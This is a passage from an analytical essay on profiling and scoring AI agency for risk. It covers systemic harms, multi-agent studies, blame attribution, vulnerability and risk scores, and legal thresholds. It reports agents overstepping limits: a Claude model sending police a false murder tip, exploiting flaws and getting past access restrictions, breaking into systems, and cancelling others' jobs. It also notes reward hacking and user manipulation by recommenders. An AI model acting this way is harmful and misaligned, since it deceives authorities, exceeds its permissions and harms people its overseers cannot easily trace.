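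They name the characteristic behind only some of these harms, but their reasoning suggests the matches below.

| Harm | Characteristic | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many small harms add up | Directness of impact | Nobody reviews each decision |
| Harm appears late | Long-term planning | The system works towards distant results |
| People can't explain the harm | Underspecification and long-term planning | Nobody chose the method, and one decision reveals little of the plan |
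| Reward hacking | Goal-directedness | The system pursues a measure of success that its designers got slightly wrong |
| Power drifts away from people | Underspecification and directness | The system needs neither instructions nor approval |
| Power collects among a few | None in particular | Large companies own systems that can do more kinds of work |

The last match is the weakest, because a company could gain enormous power from a search engine that never acts for anyone. Being able to do more kinds of work is also closer to generality, which this set of characteristics leaves out.

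### Rents and recommendations

The paper's example of systemic harm is rent-setting software. ProPublica reported in 2022 that an algorithm sold by RealPage may have helped push up rents across the United States. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that competing landlords were sharing private data through the software and so competing less. The two sides agreed a proposed settlement in November 2025, in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. Under its terms, the software can't use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent, and RealPage can train it on such data only if the data is at least a year old.

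This case supports the claim that many small decisions can add up to widespread harm, though the settlement did not establish how much rents had risen. It is weaker evidence that the software's agency caused the harm. Landlords could reject the rents it recommended, so its impact was not very direct. The alleged harm came mainly from pooling competitors' data, which a human consultant could also have done. Investigators did identify a likely cause, but only after landlords had used the software for years.

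Recommender systems offer a closer link between harm and one of the characteristics. Suppose a video site's user watches 60% of the gardening videos it recommends and 40% of the angry political ones. Watching political videos is habit-forming, so after the site recommends one, the user will watch 80% of any further ones. If the site's designers reward the system only for the next recommendation, gardening is better, at 0.6 expected views against 0.4. Over ten recommendations, gardening earns 6 views and politics earns

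0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6.

A system rewarded for all ten therefore has an incentive to change what the user likes. It could learn to do this by trial and error, so the harm requires only a long training horizon, not a long planning horizon. Chan and colleagues count both as long-term planning.

They cite three papers that find this incentive in theory or with simulated users, and note that YouTube and Facebook already use reinforcement learning to recommend content. But they also say that how to measure the problem in real systems is still an open question, and that research on whether social media harms mental health or increases polarisation has produced conflicting results. Many of the suspected harms don't depend on a long training horizon, since a system trained only to get the next click may also promote angry videos. A company could test the theory by randomly assigning users to a version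 trained for immediate clicks or one trained for long-term use, then comparing how their interests had changed a year later.

### Teams of agents

Harm may also be hard to trace because several agents contributed to it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

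The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could achieve both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety goal. The average cost would then be at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

In each team, a manager divided the programming into eight parts and gave each part to a different agent. The resulting programs generally sacrificed more safety than programs written by single agents. The gap was largest for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, whose teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower, or about 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 36 for Opus 4.7, and about 1 and 5 points for the two less capable models.

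Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams less often tested the finished program, less often noticed the danger to patients, and less often tried to fix it when they did notice. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the gap shrank to about 4 points.

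That adjustment may exaggerate the effect. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours from transcripts, and the researchers gave it each run's final result beforehand. It had to support every label with a quotation, but a result showing that a program had missed many patients could still have influenced which labels it chose.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the manager made one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. The share of cases that teams caught rose by about 26 points on average. Combining this with a written safety specification was the most reliable remedy. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to focus on safety.

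The pattern was less clear in a second task, where agents built a news recommender and had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Testing, noticing and fixing problems consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. More capable models were therefore not consistently more dangerous in teams.

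These results are relevant to step 4 because no single agent's decision explains the missed patients. They don't show that more agentic systems cause more harm. Every team member used the same model as the single agent and had a narrower, more fully specified job. The difference was in how the manager divided the work, which a profile of any one member would not show.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people but share a scarce resource. In one simulation, 4 to 16 researchers had computing jobs to run overnight, but their shared budget was too small for all the jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. When each researcher had a separate Opus 5 agent that could message the others, the agents achieved 30%.

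Many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Some other models instead cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. The group's total score was usually higher in runs where this happened, so a measure of total value would have hidden the harm to the people who lost jobs or had them cut back.

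Separate agents also did worse than a single shared agent at making clinic appointments, placing group orders and getting software changes approved before a deadline. At the clinic, patients sometimes gave the details of an urgent problem over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 failed to book these patients in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts. Telling every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, and to act on information from other callers, raised the team's overall success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent.

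This is good evidence that agents can leave a group worse off while each works for its own user. But the comparison is between many agents and one, so we can't tell from it what happens as each agent becomes more agentic. An obvious way to prevent these failures is to let one agent manage everyone's resources, but that would give more power to whoever controls that agent, which puts steps 4 and 5 in tension. Better instructions worked at the clinic without centralising control, so this trade-off may often be avoidable.

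### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid filling in forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the website contained no description of a suspect.

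Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the message as spam and no investigator received it.

The case fits step 2, since nobody had told Claude to contact the police. It also shows why directness matters, because a person who had to approve each form would probably have stopped this one. It is poor evidence for step 3. Sending one form required no long plan, and Anthropic believes Claude was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. The harm also wasn't delayed in Chan and colleagues' sense, because the false tip reached the police website immediately, even though it was discovered late.

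Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or accessed data that required an access token or a fee. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and attributed most of the cases to persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. By that explanation, goal-directedness played a larger role in most of them than it did in the false tip.

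Anthropic could trace these actions because it keeps transcripts of what its models do, but finding them took a lot of searching. A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one case from January, which the company found only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious. An organisation that kept no transcripts might never have learned what its agents had done.

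A critic could say these incidents count against the whole argument, because most known agent failures are immediate and local. Anthropic reports that each of the four break-ins involved a single copy of Claude, which kept to its assigned exercise and never tried to hide what it had done. The break-ins look more like ordinary industrial accidents than a slow change in society.

The reply is that sudden failures are easier to find. A search for break-ins would not reveal that an agent had slightly favoured one group of applicants across a million loan decisions. Incident reports therefore can't establish whether slow, widespread harm is rare or common. Supporting the argument requires other evidence, such as records of how different groups of applicants fare over several years.

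### Who gets the blame

The objection that talk of AI agency hides the people responsible is partly a psychological claim that researchers can test. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave each of about 160 people in Britain and the United States one of three stories in which an AI system steals money by hacking bank accounts. In the first, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking. In the second, the user asks only for money and the AI chooses to hack. In the third, the AI itself decides to seek money to gain influence. Participants rated the user and the AI separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

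| What the AI chose | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The method | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The goal and the method | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People's judgments changed greatly when the AI chose the method, which corresponds to underspecification. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference to how far people saw it as the cause. But the user's behaviour also changed between the first two stories. Ordering a crime is worse than asking for money, so people would probably have blamed the user less in the second story even if the AI's greater freedom had made no difference.

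In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI, and participants judged the human to be more of a cause even when both had performed the same action. When the researchers added the AI's developer to the story, participants rated the developer as highly causal too, and their ratings of the user fell but their ratings of the AI did not.

These results give the critics some support, but they suggest that an AI's freedom to choose its methods mainly reduces how responsible people hold its users. Participants still held the developer largely responsible when the story mentioned one. News reports and court cases may not always make the developer's role as clear. The experiments varied the AI's behavior but not the word used for it. To test whether the word "agent" itself leads people to hold anyone less responsible, researchers could give two groups the same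 story, replacing "agent" with "program" for one of them.

Chan and colleagues also argue that holding individual developers responsible is not enough, because economic pressure and company culture affect which systems developers build and how carefully they test them. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic chose to run the test on live websites and wrote the instructions that omitted forms. We can say that Claude chose to send the tip and still hold the company responsible for both decisions.

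### The comparison with ordinary automation

The most damaging objection is that software with very little agency already causes slow and widespread harm. A fixed formula that slightly underrates applicants from one part of a city could deny loans to thousands of people over ten years, with no plan and simply by following its rules.

Chan and colleagues accept that many harms of automated decision-making also apply to agentic systems, and they see their work as continuing the research on those harms. They say agentic systems differ in that they have no detailed instructions for how to do their work and can make decisions in open-ended settings over long periods without human intervention. Few systems in public use did this when the paper appeared in 2023.

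Both differences could make harm harder to prevent. An auditor can read the loan formula and find the rule that penalises the district. An agent that chose its own method might reject the same applicants because of something in their emails, and might use a different method next month. But the applicants would suffer the same kind of harm either way. The evidence that agency produces its own kind of harm is weaker than the evidence that particular characteristics make familiar harms more likely or harder to detect.

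Chan and colleagues want researchers to develop measures of agency partly to study when agency leads to harm. A fair test would compare systems that affect the same number of people. For example, researchers could have a fixed formula and an AI agent each decide the same 100,000 simulated loan applications, introduce an equally large bias into both, and measure how long auditors took to find it. If the auditors took much longer with the agent, the researchers could then restrict its choice of methods or require approval for each decision, and see which change reduced that time more.

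## Turning a profile into one score or a legal threshold

A single score puts every case in order, which a profile with several separate ratings may not do. A security team could use that order to decide which of 300 reported flaws in its company's AI agents to fix first, and a regulator with 20 inspectors could use it to decide which companies to visit. A single score can also be written into a contract, an insurance policy or a law.

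### Adding up the levels

The simplest method is to add the levels. In the preprint by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, AlphaGo's four levels add up to 7, ChatGPT-3.5's to 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 13 and the Waymo car's to 14, so the car appears to be the most agentic of the four.

However, these levels are ordinal, so the numbers 0 to 5 show only their order. A researcher could relabel the six levels of generality as 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. This keeps the order and is easy to defend, since going from one field to several may well be a bigger step than going from one board game to several. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total would rise to 15 and ChatGPT-3.5's to 12, while the other two totals would stay the same. The relabeling alone would move Claude above the car.

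The profile already ranks three of the pairs, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-3.5, without any arithmetic, and relabelling can't reverse their order. In each of the other three pairs, either system can come first, depending on the labels. The sum therefore adds only rankings that depend on the choice of labels.

A rating on one dimension can also hide a weighted sum of different behaviors. Lassiter and Bent describe the Tool Dexterity Index, which gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool, −0.5 for ignoring a better one and −1 for misusing a tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that chooses well six times out of ten, ignores a better tool twice and misuses one twice scores (6 − 1 − 2) / 10, or 0.3. Every misuse counts twice as much against the agent as ignoring a better tool, even if the misuse deletes a customer's records.

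### Weights, products, maximums and cut-offs

A weighted sum lets people decide how much each dimension counts:

score = w₁ × autonomy + w₂ × efficacy + w₃ × goal complexity + w₄ × generality.

The car is one level above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy and efficacy, equal on goal complexity, and one level below on generality. If the weights on autonomy, efficacy and generality are w₁, w₂ and w₄, the car's score is higher by w₁ + w₂ − w₄, so Claude ranks first only if generality has more weight than autonomy and efficacy combined. A road safety regulator would reject those weights, but a labour ministry worried about which systems could replace the most workers might accept them.

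Weights make this judgement visible, but they don't solve the labelling problem. Anyone who uses them also assumes that a lower level on one dimension can always make up for a higher level on another. The table compares this assumption with those behind three other methods.

| Method | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Waymo car | What it assumes about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7 | 10 | 13 | 14 | Low levels make up for high ones |
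| Product | 6 | 36 | 108 | 128 | Each dimension multiplies the danger from the others |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Only the highest level matters |
| Autonomy and efficacy both at least 4 | No | No | No | Yes | Danger requires both, and starts at level 4 |

Multiplying the scores makes sense if harm requires several properties at once. A system that can only observe has an efficacy of 0, so its product is 0 however autonomous it is. But a product can badly underrate a powerful system with a narrow purpose. A program that controls a dam's floodgates without supervision might rate A.5, E.5, GC.1 and G.1, for a product of 25, which is below ChatGPT-3.5's 36. If the researcher numbers the levels from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, the two systems tie at 144.

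Using the highest level in a profile as its score would rank the dam program first, at 5. It also counts level 3 for generality as equal to level 3 for autonomy, which is why AlphaGo ties with ChatGPT-3.5. It doesn't account for combinations of levels either, so a system at level 4 on every dimension scores the same as one at level 4 on a single dimension and lower on the rest.

Separate cut-offs are the only method in the table that needs nothing more than the order of the levels. If someone relabels level 4 as level 9, the cut-off becomes 9 and the same systems fall on each side of it. But cut-offs don't rank the systems on the same side, and a badly chosen rule can exempt obviously dangerous systems. For example, the rule in the table would exempt a system that had nearly complete control of a power station but rated A.3 because it consulted someone before critical decisions.

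### Scoring a vehicle in its surroundings

Engineers faced this problem with military and rescue robots before language-model agents existed. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang and Messina, 2007) describes a framework from NIST, the US standards agency, that measures an unmanned vehicle along three axes: how complex its mission is, how difficult its environment is, and how independent it is of people. Each axis has its own metrics. NIST groups those for mission complexity under tactical behaviour, collaboration, planning and situational awareness. RoboticLab's teaching page *Autonomy levels* explains that ALFUS combines the results of several tests into an autonomy level and is not itself a test.

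Including the mission and the environment prevents a machine from earning a high score by doing an easy task without help. But it can produce a score that has little to do with independence. Suppose the three axes count equally and run from 0 to 10. A robot lawnmower that scores 9 for independence and 2 on each of the other axes averages 4.3. A bomb-disposal robot that an operator steers most of the time might score 3 for independence, 8 for its mission and 9 for its environment, an average of 6.7. An army choosing equipment might find that ranking useful, but a regulator deciding which machine needs closer supervision would do better to look at the independence score.

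### Scoring a security flaw

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has adapted it for AI agents. The adapted system, AIVSS, is based on the idea that the same flaw does more damage in a more capable agent. For example, if a flaw exposes a database to a passive reporting tool, an attacker may see some records, while an agent with the same flaw might read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor.

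An assessor rates the agent on ten factors, including autonomy, tools, memory and the ability to modify itself. Each factor gets 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is partial and 1 if it is full. The calculation in version 0.8, from March 2026, is

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M.

F is the sum of the ten factors. T depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and is 0.97 by default. M is 1 if the company's safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

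In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker sends a customer-service agent a message that causes errors in other agents downstream. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1, and the factors add up to 8. The uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 2.25, so the final score is 9.35, which rounds to 9.4. This moves the flaw from "high" to "critical", which starts at 9.

An earlier version of AIVSS averaged the flaw's score and the agent's score, then applied the multiplier. With the same inputs, it would give (7.1 + 8) / 2 × 0.97, or 7.3, which is only "high". The difference comes entirely from OWASP's choice of formula.

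OWASP warns that the scores are not interval data. It advises against averaging them and recommends treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. This is good advice about the final scores, but the formula has already added up ordinal ratings by assuming that "partial" is worth exactly half of "full". The assumption matters little in the example, because the flaw would drop to "high" only if "partial" were worth about 0.1 or less.

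A more serious problem is that the agent's abilities can affect the score far more than the severity of the flaw does. OWASP calls these abilities a "force multiplier", but multiplying a trivial flaw should give a small result, whereas the formula can add most of the difference between the flaw's CVSS score and 10. If an agent had all ten factors in full, a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 would get 9.7, so every flaw in that agent would count as critical. Even for the agent in the example, whose factors add up to 8, the most trivial flaw would score 7.8, or "high".

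OWASP partly anticipates this. It says that a large uplift on a minor flaw means the deployment is the main source of risk, and recommends restricting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy instead of focusing on the flaw. This advice may be right, but it doesn't help the security team decide which of its agent's 300 flaws to fix first. The team would learn more from the CVSS score and the list of factors than from the combined number.

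The formula also gives the ten factors equal weight for every flaw, even though OWASP's own guide identifies autonomy, tools and natural-language control as the most important factors when an attacker misuses an agent's tools.

Other schemes treat safeguards very differently. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Risk Scoring* numbers risks from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) and multiplies that number by the share of the risk that remains unaddressed. A critical risk with partial safeguards scores 4 × 0.5, or 2, the same as a medium risk with none. With full safeguards, any risk scores 0. OWASP never reduces a score by more than a third, because it doubts that any safeguard can anticipate everything an agent might do. It calls that limit provisional until companies report how well their safeguards work.

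### Letting one high rating decide

Adding up risk scores can hide a serious risk. Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Severity Calculations*, for example, gives 50 points for a high risk, 25 for a medium one and 10 for a low one. An agent with one high risk and two low ones gets 70 points, which the company labels "medium".

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) designed the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* to avoid this. A company rates each of its agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, what it has authority to do, how many people it could harm, whether its actions are reversible and how sensitive its data is. An agent goes in the high-risk tier if it scores a 3 on any dimension or reaches the top level of Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, where the user can only watch.

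For example, a question-answering system that advises doctors might score 17 points over the twelve dimensions. Its average of 1.42 is below the scheme's 1.5 threshold for medium risk, but ARC rates it high-risk because it handles regulated medical data, which scores a 3. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low ratings should offset a high one.

They also say that the average helps to separate low from medium risk, but under their rules it never does. An agent is low-risk only if all twelve ratings are 1, so its average must also be 1. If any rating is 2, the agent is at least medium-risk, whatever the average. ARC therefore takes the maximum rating, and companies could drop the average without changing any tier.

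The maximum is easy to explain but sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a rater has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each of twelve dimensions, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, so nearly half of all lower-risk agents would end up in the top tier.

A single rating that is too low can also change a system's risk level. One of the illustrative examples is an agent that makes purchases and payments. Liu and colleagues give it 1 for authority to act, which their rubric reserves for systems that only read or advise. The rubric gives 3 for full authority to carry out transactions. A 3 would make the agent high-risk, but the 1 makes it medium-risk, which ranks it below an agent that answers doctors' questions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

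None of the seven examples that Liu and colleagues give is low-risk. Even a tool that suggests the next line of code, and can't change a file itself, is medium-risk because it remembers the current session and may see confidential code. Liu and colleagues accept that critics may find the scheme too restrictive, and give the example of software that transcribes medical consultations in Britain's National Health Service, which is high-risk but has proved useful. They reply that identifying risks early will help such products last. But if most agents end up in the top tier, a company still has to decide which to examine first.

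### Bans and certificates

A threshold matters more when crossing it makes a system illegal. Chan and colleagues suggest that it might be collectively beneficial to agree on a level of agency above which nobody could use a system in certain sectors, such as energy, finance, health care, criminal justice and the military. They don't say how to calculate that level or where to set it. A limit on total agency would run into the labelling problem, so a law would probably need separate cut-offs. For instance, it could prohibit hospitals from using any system that both chooses a treatment and gives it without a doctor's approval.

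*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit on development instead of use. Its five-level scale ranks programs by how much of their operation the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond limits that people have set in advance.

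They argue that risks grow as people give up control, while the benefits of giving up all control are unclear. They reviewed research and marketing material on agents and considered how more autonomy would affect values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that autonomy could help or harm some values, including efficiency, but concluded that it increased the risks to safety, privacy and security, because an agent that writes its own code may get around safeguards that its developers thought were secure.

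Supporters of a ban on AI agents that write code cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way to North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the mistake. The incident is a strong argument for keeping a person between a computer's report and a missile launch, but a weaker one for the ban, because the warning computers did not write code.

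The definition also creates difficult cases. Claude Code writes and runs new code, so whether it is fully autonomous depends on whether its permissions count as limits set in advance. A Waymo car drives through traffic without a driver, but it wouldn't qualify unless it wrote its own software, so a regulator who wanted to prevent physical harm would have to consider efficacy as well.

Some researchers want to build fully autonomous systems, either to understand human intelligence or because they expect very general AI to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge these aims but reply that people should keep some control over such systems too. Their opponents could agree and still object to a ban on development, since developers could study a fully autonomous agent in a sealed simulation. Feng and colleagues think careful development may be justified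 in such a setting.

Feng and colleagues suggest certificates instead of a ban. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body with an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent won't exceed the level claimed. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer added a tool for editing databases, or moved the agent to a different environment, it would have to renew the certificate.

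An autonomy certificate has two advantages over a general limit on agency. It covers one dimension, so nobody has to add it to scores on other dimensions, and it applies to a specific combination of model and tools rather than a brand name. But an autonomy level gives little information about the damage an agent could do, so a buyer would also need to know the agent's efficacy.

### Watching for movement

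A system can also become riskier without anyone changing it. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, give the example of medical software that a hospital introduces only to advise doctors. If the doctors come to trust it and rarely reject its recommendations, it is making the decisions in practice, although it is still officially classed as "advisory".

They recommend that regulators track systems along three dimensions: who makes the decisions, how far the system runs without human intervention, and how responsibility for the results is shared. Regulators would watch for important transitions: when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples, when a system starts to make decisions instead of only supplying information, when people can judge only the results because they can't follow the process, and when the behaviour of a group of systems matters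 more than that of any single one.

Categories would remain, but regulators could move the boundaries. Engin and Hand compare this to lending, where a bank scores every applicant on the same scale but demands a higher score during a recession. They also mention body mass index, where doctors use thresholds of 25 for "overweight" and 30 for "obese".

Body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, both measured in equal units from a true zero. Someone who weighs 80 kg and is 1.75 m tall has an index of 26.1, and switching to pounds and inches would rescale everyone's index without changing the order. Autonomy and efficacy have no such units, but regulators could still track something countable, such as the share of recommendations that doctors reject. If that share fell from 15% to 1%, they could investigate whether the software had become more accurate or the doctors had stopped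 checking.

Engin and Hand accept that rules can also change too often. A company that designs a product to meet one standard may face a different one by the time the product goes on sale. Regulators could reduce this problem by collecting data continuously but changing the thresholds only on fixed dates.

### How the law uses autonomy

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions autonomy but doesn't score it. It defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which the Act's introductory text explains as some degree of independence from human involvement. Autonomy therefore helps determine whether the Act covers a system. The provider's obligations then depend mostly on the system's purpose, so software that screens job applicants faces stricter rules than software that recommends films, even if the film software is more autonomous.

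Autonomy appears again in Annex XIII, which lists what the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The list includes the model's level of autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks, the tools it can use, its size and its number of users. This resembles a profile, since the annex gives no formula for combining the items. The Act also has a much simpler test, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. That number is easier to check, but it doesn't directly measure how the model acts.

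Liu and colleagues say that the Act came too early to consider agentic AI. This criticism is partly fair because the Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition is broad enough to include them. Liu and colleagues also report that the US Federal Reserve's guidance to banks on the risks of their models explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI.

Singapore published a voluntary framework specifically for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval. An organisation can follow that advice without calculating an overall score for the agent.

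### Gaming the cut-off

Any cut-off gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Under ARC, an agent whose user can only watch is automatically high-risk. If the developer adds a button that the user must press before important actions, the agent drops a level on the autonomy scale and may become medium-risk. Feng and colleagues recognise this weakness. They consider the risks similar for an agent that can earn money alone and one that can do so after a simple approval from its user, although the two agents have different levels.

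A company could also split an agent in two. Suppose one agent reads confidential files but can't contact anyone outside the company, while another can send messages outside but holds no confidential data. ARC might rate each as medium-risk. It gives a group the highest tier of any member, so the pair would be medium-risk too, even if the first agent could pass files to the second. A rule about combinations would cover this case, for example by applying to any connected agents that could together read confidential data and send it outside.

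Complicated scores don't prevent gaming, and may make it harder to notice. In OWASP's example, requiring human approval for every action would reduce the autonomy factor from 1 to 0, but the score would fall only from 9.4 to 9.1. Persuading the assessor that the company's safeguards are "strong" would reduce the score to 6.3, which is "medium". Human approval might count towards strong safeguards, and OWASP requires evidence that the safeguards work. But a company that cared mainly about its score would gain more by arguing for a better safeguards rating than by removing several of the agent's powers.

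This is a good reason to prefer simple rules, even though they will misclassify some systems. A car travelling at 31 miles per hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 29, yet a limit of 30 is useful because drivers understand it and the police can measure speed. A rule that an agent may not pay anyone more than £10,000 without approval is useful for similar reasons. The company's engineers can build it into the software, and an inspector can check compliance in the payment records, without having to agree on whether the agent is at A.3 or A.4.

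The rule would need to cover several payments to the same supplier, or the agent could get around it by sending £9,000 twice. The regulator would also have to check that the person responsible really reviews payments before approving them. An inspector could put an obviously wrong invoice in the agent's queue and see whether that person refused to pay it.

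## What profiles have added to risk analysis

A profile of an AI agent is worth making if it helps people judge what that agent could do wrong and which safeguard would stop it. Choosing a payment limit, for example, requires this judgement, although an inspector can then enforce a £10,000 limit without knowing anything else about the agent. A label such as "high-risk" doesn't identify the possible failures or the right safeguard, and a general list of hazards does so only in part.

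### Matching safeguards to dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the strongest example of how a profile could help. The table lists the safeguards they match to low and high ratings on their four dimensions.

| Dimension | Low rating | High rating |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Review the system from time to time | Monitor it continuously and keep a way to override it |
| Efficacy | Use basic controls if it stays in a contained environment | Require thorough safety measures and assess its impact |
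| Goal complexity | Compare its output with its instructions | Use methods that help people check work they can't easily judge, or examine the model's internal reasoning |
| Generality | Write rules for one field | Write rules that apply across fields |

A device that adjusts hospital patients' insulin might rate A.4, E.3, GC.1 and G.1, while a program that drafts the timetable for the hospital's operating theatres might rate A.2, E.3, GC.4 and G.2. Despite these differences, a regulator might label both "high-risk medical AI" and require the same safeguards.

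The dosing device has a simple goal, so engineers can test it against known correct doses. But it acts while patients sleep, so it needs an alarm and a firm dose limit. The scheduling program needs less monitoring because a manager approves each timetable. It is harder to verify, though, because a timetable can look efficient while making some patients wait too long.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't test whether matching safeguards to dimensions prevents harm, and the matching could mislead someone who considered one dimension at a time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Continuous monitoring, the safeguard for high autonomy, would probably have been too slow. Denying the agent permission to delete backups would have limited its efficacy and made the damage easier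 to repair.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note safety researchers' concern that very capable agents could escape the environments meant to confine them, so a low efficacy rating based on containment is only as reliable as that containment.

### The same failure at different levels of autonomy

Wang and colleagues also give some evidence that a dimension can add information to a list of hazards. They sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, then coded each incident as low autonomy, where the user takes part in every step, or high autonomy, where the agent takes the lead. All 12 kinds occurred at both levels but took different forms at each.

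AI systems can fail by doing more than the user asked. In a low-autonomy case, a student asked an image tool to make her photograph look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In a high-autonomy case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Both cases have the same hazard label, but only the shopping agent needs a spending control.

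The comparison is qualitative, and the researchers made it knowing each incident's autonomy level. They drew no conclusions from the number of incidents at each level because the databases contain only failures that became public. They used only two levels because reports rarely had enough detail about things like approval requirements.

### Risk arguments that need several traits

Profiles can also clarify arguments about much more advanced AI, because many of these arguments apply only to systems with several traits at once. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo listed six traits that make a system more agentic:

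- Self-awareness means that the system understands it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning means that it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- Consequentialism means that it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale means that its choices take account of effects far away and far in the future.
- Coherence means that the whole system works towards the plan it judges best.
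- Flexibility means that it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

Ngo treated each trait as a matter of degree. AlphaGo plans well and chooses moves by their likely outcomes, but it has no self-awareness in this sense and considers nothing beyond the board. Making it better at Go would therefore do little to make it the kind of system that worries Ngo.

The argument in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) depends on AI systems having three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining and keeping power would achieve. A system without strategic awareness might be excellent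 at planning but fail to recognize that controlling more computers would help it carry out its plans.

Two people who disagree about whether Carlsmith's argument applies to a coding agent could use a profile to locate the disagreement. Both might accept that the agent can carry out complex plans, since it rates GC.4, but disagree about its strategic awareness, meaning whether it understands the uses of power. None of the five main sets of dimensions scores strategic awareness directly, so they would need a separate test, such as checking whether the agent sees what an administrator's password would let it do beyond the current task.

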